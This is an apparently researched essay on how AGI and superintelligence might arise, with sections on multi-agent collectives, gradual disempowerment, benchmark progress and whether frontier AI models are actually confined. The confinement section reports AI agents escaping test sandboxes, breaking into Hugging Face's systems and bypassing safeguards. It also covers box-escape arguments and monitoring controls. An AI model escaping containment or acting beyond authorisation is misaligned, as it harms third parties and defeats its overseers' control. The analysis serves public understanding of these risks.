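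Having abilities that no member has is a low standard for superintelligence, since even a town with a baker and a dentist meets it. Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence is much higher, and the RAND claim needs examples that meet it. A natural test would be to compare the whole AI ecosystem with the best single model working with a well-run organisation of people. If the model and organisation did about as well as the ecosystem at most things, the claim would be false by Bostrom's standard. But the author's practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether the ecosystem counts as a superintelligence. Rules that cover only a few leading laboratories will miss open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

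### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and early developer of virtual reality, has argued for decades against seeing a mind in the network. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he warned that people make machines look clever by lowering their own standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, bankers trusted algorithms that were supposed to calculate the risk of bad loans. Users who adjust to a network without noticing can mistake it for a superior intelligence.

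Jaron Lanier also thinks that talk of a network mind hides the people who did the work. An online encyclopaedia or a translation program draws on the work of many people, most of them unpaid and unnamed. In *There Is No A.I.* (2023), an essay in The New Yorker, he proposed treating the new systems as a form of social collaboration. People whose work makes a valuable difference to a result could then receive credit and perhaps payment.

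Lanier's warning about lower standards applies well to vague claims, such as the claim that a superintelligence is already spread across the world's devices. It applies less where people can check the answer without trusting the machine. Engineers can test whether a bridge design bears the load, and a mathematical proof's validity doesn't depend on whether it impresses people. Lanier's point about credit is mostly moral. A network could depend entirely on human authors' work and still outperform them, just as a physicist who learned from textbooks can discover something new.

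Evans and colleagues' view of language models, however, is awkwardly close to Lanier's. Both describe the models as a residue of human communication, but Evans and colleagues conclude that intelligence is moving into machines, while Lanier concludes that it belongs to people. Experiments can show what a network can do, but they can't settle this disagreement over who deserves the credit.

### Several routes at once

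Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, a new kind of AI, large collectives of agents, and AI that improves AI research. They say these routes may run in parallel, and they do not choose between one mind and many. Matija Franklin co-wrote both their report and the patchwork paper, so a researcher can take the patchwork idea seriously without dismissing the alternatives.

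The two DeepMind papers differ on when the collective forms. In the patchwork hypothesis, many agents below human level together form the first AGI. Genewein and colleagues describe a route in which AGI already exists and a very large number of AGIs then form a superintelligence. On that route, a single human-like mind could arrive first, so someone who expects vast collectives of AI in the 2040s could still expect a single mind in the near term.

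The collectives could be enormous. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round down. Ten years of that growth would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, so people could run ten billion AI instances for every one they can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and that more advanced systems may use up much of the gain.

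*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) is a shorter essay that repeats the four routes. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), an iXBT article about the essay, reports Genewein's view that speed and numbers alone might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, though they do not guarantee every ability it would need. The article also lists drawbacks of using more agents. They spend more effort coordinating as their numbers grow, pass errors to one another, and may manipulate one another or collude.

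### Losing control without a rebellion

If general ability comes from a network of AI systems, people could lose control without any single system deceiving its makers and escaping, the way one does in the best-known stories about AI catastrophe. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), a post by AI safety researcher Andrew Critch on the forum LessWrong, describes how this could happen.

Critch's story begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that automate more of their management outcompete the rest. Mostly automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then begin to trade mainly with one another, because AI systems negotiate faster than people. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, which can keep running without outside supplies. The companies replace their remaining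 workers, who get generous retirement packages.

At first almost everyone benefits, since goods are cheap and plentiful. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, but they can't show that any customer has been harmed either. Each company pursues something like maximum production, although its real aims are hidden in the networks that run it. By the time people realise that these aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for almost everything and cannot shut them down. Together, the companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

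Critch called the underlying cause a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to much the same result whichever agents carry it out. If one company's board refused to automate, a competitor would take its customers, so fixing or removing any single AI would change little. Christiano disagreed in the comments and saw the story mainly as a failure to align individual systems. An AI manager that really served its shareholders would presumably tell them that its business was going to kill them and help them do something about it.

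Christiano's answer works best when the harm is large and easy to trace. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process in which each step may be what somebody wanted. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make things and pass them on. When AI can fill these roles more cheaply, the institutions lose a reason to serve human interests, even if nobody gives them a new goal.

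A government that depends on taxing wages has to keep its population healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from taxing automated companies, it would lose much less by neglecting the population, as some states that live on oil revenue already do. Voters could object, but the companies would have more money for lobbying, and AI systems might write most of the news that voters read. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would make the others worse in this way. People who owned shares in the automated companies would still have an income, but only as long as courts and police protected their property.

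Neither account shows that disempowerment is likely. People would have years to notice the slow version, and AI loyal to ordinary users might help them organise against it. The argument does show that aligning every AI with its own user may not be enough, since users compete. A company may use its loyal AI to lobby against everyone else.

Tomašev and colleagues would deal with such dangers by regulating the market in which agents meet. They would put this whole economy in a box, separate from the open internet, the real financial system and critical infrastructure, and let information and money through only at gates that people define and monitor. Every agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and would put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop trading if agents suddenly began to interact much faster or one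 group started to seize resources. They think this could be easier than controlling a single AGI, because regulators can observe trades between agents more easily than what happens inside one mind.

The box has the same weakness as the one Chalmers considered, since every opening that makes it useful is also a way out. The paper calls this the leakage problem. It suggests requiring human approval for actions with real-world consequences, but acknowledges that agents could make more requests than people can handle. If a million agents each needed ten approvals a day, and each approval took a minute, the market would need about 21,000 people working eight-hour days without a break. Safer agents may also cost more and run more slowly, so customers will tend to choose less safe ones unless the rules reward safety.

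Owners would be responsible for what their agents did, but an outcome may result from a chain of forty agents with thirty owners. Neely argues that one named person should answer for the whole arrangement, whoever supplied the parts. This is practical advice for a company that assembled its own network, but it is harder to apply to a production web, which nobody assembled. According to the December article, the DeepMind proposal acknowledges that the systems for identifying and auditing agents do not yet exist at the necessary scale, and that people can copy or forge identifiers. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers could also stay out of the regulated market.

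## How close are the strongest systems to a human-like mind?

The patchwork hypothesis is most plausible if single AI systems stay much narrower than people for some time. By late 2026 the best systems could finish many software tasks that take a skilled person days, and could learn unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people need. But they were unreliable at ordinary research work and did not get better at a job over months, as an employee does. So they are not yet human-like, and it is unclear whether they will be by 2031.

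### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a way to compare AI agents with people by the length of the tasks the agents can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that shows how each agent's success rate falls as the human time rises. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person 16 hours, even if the agent needs only one hour.

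METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours or more, is at least 270 times as long as its estimate of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. The recent estimates are rough, however. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate its limit.

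METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

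A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. When the Mythos result caused alarm online, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success does not measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with this kind of AI. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. The 80% horizon for Mythos is about four hours, according to the chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

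Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of about five hours, close to METR's actual figure, and a 99% horizon of only 14 minutes. Someone who wants an agent to run a payroll needs something like 99% reliability. But low reliability does much less harm where a computer can check the answer. Someone who wants a proof or a faster program can run the agent four times and keep whichever answer passes the check. If the attempts were independent, at least one of the four would succeed at a 16-hour task about 94% of the time.

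The time horizon is also a limited measure of breadth because its tasks have checkable answers. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR had acknowledged between its original tasks and real work: a computer could score every task, no task involved other agents, resources were seldom scarce, and few tasks penalized mistakes. A hospital manager, by contrast, has to divide a fixed budget among departments that all want more, and may not know for years whether the decision was right.

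The November update tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check each attempt, but it is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. But these two tasks are a small sample of human judgement, and models might do better at others.

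### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains original mathematics problems with definite answers, the hardest of which are in Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems in September 2026, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its problems are too easy to show differences between the best models.

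This is strong evidence of ability in one field, and it shows that AI can do some mathematics that people find hard. It is weaker evidence of breadth, because the benchmark supplies the problems, while a research mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth two years of work.

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a system can learn something new. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers.

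In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. Memory made more difference than extra thinking. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", 34 points higher than its score in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

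Other models show the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how retained reasoning and compaction raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Strands Agents claims that its competing harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it suggests that the low scores earlier in 2026 were partly a result of models losing their train of thought after every move, which would also make a person do badly.

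ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and that harness is fairer for comparing companies. The higher score, achieved with an adapter, seems more relevant to whether a whole system can learn a new game, because the adapter helps a model remember but doesn't tell it the rules. Marcus argues that much of the recent progress comes from tools and harnesses rather than larger models. He may be right, but this matters more for predicting whether larger models will keep improving than for judging what the combined system can do.

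Astra also learned efficiently. At its maximum reasoning setting in the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and now says Astra has reached human parity on this measure. ARC Prize still doesn't claim Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are small and closed, and the same action always has the same effect, which is rarely true when dealing with customers or colleagues.

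### Real work at AI companies

Companies' records of their own work are messier than benchmarks but reflect ordinary jobs more closely. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

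A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours. For work of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. This is fast progress, but agents still could not complete most tasks of either length without help, so they cannot yet work as independent colleagues.

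Success rates vary widely around the averages, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an iXBT article about the post. They succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments to train and test models, and 25% at writing the software that runs models for users. The last figure is surprising, since coding is supposed to be what these systems do best. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the actual improvement could be faster or slower than it looks.

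Naam thinks such records discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's data give task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. It times people with general programming skill, and an expert who already knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take its researchers a little under three hours. METR's latest result at the same success rate is about a week, roughly 15 times as long, so the choice of whom to time could explain most of the difference.

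The gap at 80% is harder to explain. If only length mattered, agents that succeed half the time on tasks of just under three hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes. Naam's figure is 16 minutes, which suggests that agents also fail at many short tasks because of the kind of work involved. An AI that fails this way lacks some of a person's breadth, and giving it more time won't necessarily help.

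METR found a similar limit when it compared agents and people by cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. People had spent about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed. The two best models sped up training by about 1% and 1.5%, on budgets of up to $10,000 per run, and the project's maintainer found many of their ideas unoriginal. All six models were older than Astra, and the easy improvements had already been made.

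People also still supply most of the judgement at OpenAI. The company's specialists credited humans with most of the key ideas behind Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Staff thought they were still better at choosing research directions and at assessing code and data, but one was not at all sure this would last.

### Learning a job over months

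A good bookkeeper makes fewer mistakes after six months than in the first week, having learned which supplier sends every invoice twice and which manager has to approve a late payment. AI products mostly lack this kind of learning, because the trained network normally stays the same while people use it. An agent can learn from the text it is given and keep notes, but the next agent starts with the same network.

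Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a book excerpt, compares today's models to a consultant you can hire only once. Each new consultant can read what the previous ones wrote, but does a limited amount of work and then leaves. The excerpt contrasts these models with a machine that could join a team indefinitely and do a whole job from start to finish.

How much this matters depends on how much of a job can be written down. Supplier habits and approval rules are easy to record. Knowing which explanations from a sales department are probably untrue is harder to put into notes, and even an experienced bookkeeper may not be able to explain it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that preserved reasoning can support quick learning within a short game, but not whether the same method works over six months, when the record may run to millions of words and much of it is out of date.

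Developers could also retrain a model on its own experience, but if engineers have to do this for every new employer, the engineers are doing part of the learning. This is one reason Byrnes has doubts about language models.

### Why matching people on tests is not enough

Tests designed for people leave out abilities that test-takers can be assumed to have. Someone who does well in a difficult accounting exam can usually also read a letter, remember yesterday's meeting and ask for help when confused. An AI can pass the exam without these other abilities. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test by 2018 but were still useless for most tasks.

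Today's systems are much more useful than earlier ones and pass a much wider range of tests, so the old results are not a good reason to dismiss the new ones. But most benchmarks still favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to mark, so an AI can improve on hundreds of tests without improving much at work that is hard to score.

A system can also be strong without being like a person. In a survey of 101 research staff at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would have given up 40% of their team's members for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. These answers are opinions, not measures of output, but they suggest that the staff find the agents very useful. An agent that fails at a quarter of its tasks may still be very valuable if it is cheap, works without tiring and can run as 16 copies at once.

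Employers can also redesign jobs to suit AI. Coey's *On Jaggedness* argues that existing jobs reflect what made economic sense before AI, and that firms may gain a lot by making work less messy and easier to divide. A law firm might have an AI read 10,000 contracts and pass the 50 strangest to a lawyer, although no lawyer's job was ever organized that way. Coey expects people to build sequences of tasks in which AI is better than humans at every step. AI could then act very independently there while still failing at things most adults can do.

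On safety, Coey worries that AI's abilities may be uneven in an alien way that institutions are not built to handle. An interviewer can usually assume that a candidate who explains a subject clearly also understands it, but with an AI that assumption may fail without warning. A system with a few superhuman skills, such as breaking into computers, could be dangerous long before it had the breadth of a human mind.

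### Forecasts and what they predict

Forecasts of human-level AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century, partly because they refer to different things. The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, described a fast scenario in terms of the length of software tasks. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

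| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | AI that completes software tasks that take a person more than a year | End of 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that can pass for a person in a text chat, do well on tests of language and school mathematics, and learn an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that can pass a two-hour imitation test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs, and control a robot that assembles a model car | October 2032 |
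| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The two Metaculus dates, both from July 2026, are the clearest evidence that definitions matter. They are about four years apart, probably mostly because the questions differ, since each came from roughly 1,800 or 1,900 forecasters on the same site. The second question requires a robot, so someone could expect AI to do all office work by 2029 and still give a much later date for the model car. On the institute's panel, where everyone used the same definition, experts and superforecasters differed by only three years.

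The institute's definition is demanding because it requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AI overtook the best tenth of professionals in 499 out of 500 occupations by 2032 but took until 2050 to overtake psychotherapists, the definition would not be met until 2050. The uneven abilities of current systems make such a delay quite likely. Someone who cared mainly about the economy would probably date the important change to 2032.

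The median of 2050 also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which they gave a median chance of 80%. Combining the two figures gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, though medians from a group don't combine exactly. Some of the 18-year gap between the panel and the second Metaculus question must come from disagreement about the speed of progress, because neither definition is simply stricter than the other. The institute's doesn't require a robot, for example.

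The AI 2027 entry describes a scenario, not a median forecast, and the AI Futures Project has since updated its views. METR's result of about a week is well behind the scenario, in which AI completes months-long tasks by late 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimate that METR's horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months.

Naam's figures for real work help show what such a rate would mean. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week takes a little over seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach 80% reliability on week-long research tasks in about two and a half years, by the spring of 2029. If each takes a year, it would get there in 2034, after the end of the near term. Naam finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend, but five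 months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

The views of two well-known sceptics contradict the Metaculus forecasts less directly than they may seem to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His claim is about the method, so it could still be true if someone built human-level AI another way in 2030. Marcus disputes that Astra is AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (2026), but this is a judgement about the present and doesn't commit him to a date.

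### A test that would settle more

Leaving one system for six months in a job it has never done would be a better test than another exam, which would not resolve much because each side could predict how it would explain the result. The system's makers could give it any general tools before it started, but could not adapt it afterwards. It could keep notes or change its own network, but only without help from engineers.

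The employer would give the AI the same introduction as several new human employees and record how often each needed help or made a costly mistake. The job should involve other people, changing priorities and some decisions whose results take months to appear. Bookkeeping at an unfamiliar firm would be a reasonable start. The same system should then move to an unrelated job, perhaps organising a festival or handling tenants' complaints, to test whether its makers had prepared it only for bookkeeping.

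If the AI improved about as fast as the people in both jobs, it would be hard to deny that it was human-like, at least for desk work. If it did well on the first day but still needed the same corrections in the sixth month, the comparison with a one-time consultant would be right. If it succeeded only after engineers built a new harness for each job, the group of people and machines would have shown general ability, but the AI alone would not have.

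## Are advanced systems in fact kept in boxes?

A company could not run the six-month job test on a sealed AI, because a bookkeeper has to write to suppliers and look at bank statements. Most paid work needs such contact with the outside world. AI companies confine their newest models for a while, and have done so more strictly since October 2026, but within months they usually sell access to millions of people.

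### Safe but useless

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say developers "won't" keep AI in a box. They wrote this in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book about the danger of superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that, fifteen years ago, sceptics thought nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They replied that its builders could easily seal it off by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. The AI would be safe but useless, since it couldn't cure a disease or invent anything, and people build advanced AI because they want it to have large effects. Yudkowsky and Soares now find the question quaint. Companies connect their systems to everything they can, because an AI that can read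 a customer's email and search the web earns more than one that can't, and a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one.

They also argue that a box wouldn't work even if a company used one. Suppose a superintelligence is allowed to talk only to Alice, who builds what it designs. If no human could have invented these designs, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, and the AI will in effect be acting through her. It therefore doesn't need to persuade her to release it, as Yudkowsky persuaded some of his opponents to release him in the role-plays.

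The argument about Alice applies to an AI whose work nobody can check, so it matters less for the first human-like system. Even a far more capable AI could do some useful work from inside a box, such as writing mathematical proofs. A simple program could check every step, even if no person understood the whole proof. "Safe but useless" is therefore a little too strong. But a company that sold only proofs would earn much less than one whose AI also answered email and wrote software, so the commercial argument still holds.

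The best-known believers in the danger of a single superintelligent mind agree with their critics on this point, and few people on either side still predict that advanced systems will be confined. Hanson made the same commercial argument about brain emulations. A Lawfare review that questions the book's case also notes that businesses are trying to build more autonomous agents because they might be useful and profitable.

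Byrnes's scenario, in which the developers don't need customers, is the main exception to the commercial argument. The argument is much stronger for companies that have to earn back the billions of dollars they spend on data centres.

### A billion users

OpenAI's models have more than a billion active users and more than two million business customers, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. Many of them use the models for more than conversation. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI advertised that the model could fill in online forms, update customer records, draft summaries in a user's email, and install and test software. OpenAI's *Accelerating the next phase of AI* reports that Codex, the company's coding agent, had over two million weekly users earlier in 2026.

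A box needs a narrow channel that people can watch. According to the same post, OpenAI's API, the service that connects its models to other companies' software, handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute. A token is a unit of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Reading all of that traffic at 250 words a minute would take about 45 million people working without a break. The channel is not narrow, though companies do watch it to some extent by using software to monitor the traffic.

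Open-weight models are even further from being in a box than ChatGPT is, because their makers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, while OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. However, open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so they are less informative about what will happen to the first human-like system.

### Access in stages

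Companies don't always release a new model to everyone at once. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI at first offered its preview of GPT-5.6 only to users selected by the US government, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. The general public had access to GPT-5.6 by July.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even faster. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Sixteen days later it began releasing Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that the company built the model to refuse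 advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI planned to give vetted security professionals less restricted access through its Daybreak programme, according to the Bulgarian newspaper article *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

These restrictions limit who can use a model or what those people can make it do, mainly to prevent misuse, whereas a box limits what the AI itself can affect. If a company gives a model to only fifty customers and each of them connects it to the internet, the model isn't confined. Astra's refusals likewise keep most users from using a few of its skills, but it still uses the others on live websites.

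OpenAI went further in late September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what it had done. Holding it back was a commercial sacrifice, but a short one. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut.

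GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released to the public that meets its High threshold for self-improvement, the ability to help make AI systems better. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this ability, so such a model should be among the last that a cautious builder would release. OpenAI sold it to developers for 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company tightened its limits on cybersecurity requests and admitted that this made the new model less useful than its predecessor even for permitted security work, so Chalmers's point about the benefits lost by boxing applies to partial restrictions too.

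### Inside the laboratory

Confinement can fail even for models that are never sold, which seem the most likely to be kept in a box. Test environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all failed to contain AI agents in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The most serious known failure came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An internal-only model was mainly responsible. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the incident joined the attack, according to METR's August report.

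OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as a research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI had never intended to release the research model and has since deactivated it (OpenAI, 2026). No customer could use it, yet it affected another company's computers. Evidence that laboratories have secret models therefore doesn't show that those models are confined.

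The failures are good evidence that the boxes companies found convenient were leaky. They don't prove that confinement is impossible, and they are much weaker evidence about a machine with no connection to anything. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards and relied on software barriers rather than physical ones. After July it cut many of the connections through which models might reach the internet, but kept some that it used to measure and record the work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

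OpenAI also stopped some of its work twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the first pause in August. The second followed a new problem on September 20 and lasted until October 1, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Such a pause delays the next model but does not confine the current one. People kept using ChatGPT during both pauses.

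The rules tightened further in October, when OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models with no internet access. To teach them to use the web well, it built an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic cut live internet access across its internal evaluations. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, so both companies had strong reasons to act.

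Taken literally, "They won't" is now wrong about training. Two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have chosen to cut their unreleased models off from the internet. For OpenAI, at least, this has taken a vast amount of computing power, which it used to look for weaknesses in its own training environments. But both companies present the measure as temporary. Anthropic says its restrictions will last until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. OpenAI says its restrictions will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't said how much better they must be.

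The result is almost the reverse of what the old picture suggests. A model in training practises on saved copies of web pages. Once it passes its tests, the company connects it to the real web and lets millions of people give it instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares were right about the products, which matter more commercially.

Between training and sale, a company's own staff use the model. Before OpenAI let more of its staff use GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it tested the model's behaviour and built a central system, Control Room, that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the company's safety report, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the controls on internal use as similar to those on external use. If so, staff use the model on much the same terms as later customers do, even though the monitoring sounds rather like a watched channel.

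### On the first day

Whether the first human-like AI will be confined depends on the stage one asks about. If a large company builds it in the next five years under rules like those of October 2026, it will probably be cut off from the live internet when it first becomes human-like, because companies train systems before selling them. So the weaker claim, that it will be confined at first, could easily turn out to be true.

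The box would still differ from the one in the original picture. It would last for weeks or months, and the company would open it in stages, giving its own employees access first. It would also hold many copies of the model, since companies train and test agents in large numbers. In the Hugging Face case, a single test involved 1,200 agents.

The company might also fail to notice that it had a human-like AI in the box. The best evidence would come from something like the six-month job test, which the model could take only after it left the box. People might recognise the first human-like AI a year after its release, and later conclude that it had already been human-like in the laboratory.

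### What would bring the sealed box back

The sealed-box picture would be much more plausible if a company withheld a model clearly better than anything on sale, did so for a year or more, and let even its own staff use it only through a narrow, monitored channel. A two-month delay is too short, and a secret model that can freely use the company's computers isn't sealed.

The long delay could happen for commercial reasons. In *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?*, an interview with Kantrowitz, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel argued that demand for computing power still exceeds supply. The two also discussed why laboratories might keep their best models to themselves. One possible reason is that a chip can't serve customers and do research at once. If an hour of computing earned $3 from customers but produced research worth $5 to the company, the company would do better to use the model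 itself. It would also avoid helping its rivals, who can be customers too.

This would give a company a commercial reason not to sell the model, but the company would still have a commercial reason to connect it. A company that kept a model for research would want it to write code, run experiments and read the latest papers. It would have little reason to accept a narrow channel unless a law, an agreement with its rivals or a bad enough accident forced it to. An agreement seems more likely to last than one company's good intentions, because it would bind competitors too. The US government has already chosen the first users of one model, so it could conceivably insist on much stricter limits for a more dangerous one.

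Outsiders might notice the long delay. If a company published results that no product on the market could reproduce a year later, it would probably have a much better model that it wasn't selling. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether that model was sealed, because they would need inspectors inside the laboratory with permission to check what the model could reach and how many people could talk to it.

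## Can one project pull far ahead of the rest?

Since OpenAI's GPT-4 lost its lead in February 2024, no company has held first place among released models for much more than seven months. A company that withheld its best model for a year might gain a lead that nobody outside could measure. The best reason to expect longer leads is that AI now helps improve AI, so a company slightly ahead could use its better model to get further ahead. This feedback seems to be getting stronger, but it probably can't sustain itself yet.

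### How the 2008 predictions turned out

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2008, they also disagreed about several things that are now easier to judge.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, brain emulation or other AI? | Emulation, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky |
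| Can AI projects easily use one another's work? | Yes, as designs become more alike | No | Hanson |
| Does progress depend on huge amounts of computing? | Largely | Much less than on better algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Yes | Much less, with the right design | Unclear |
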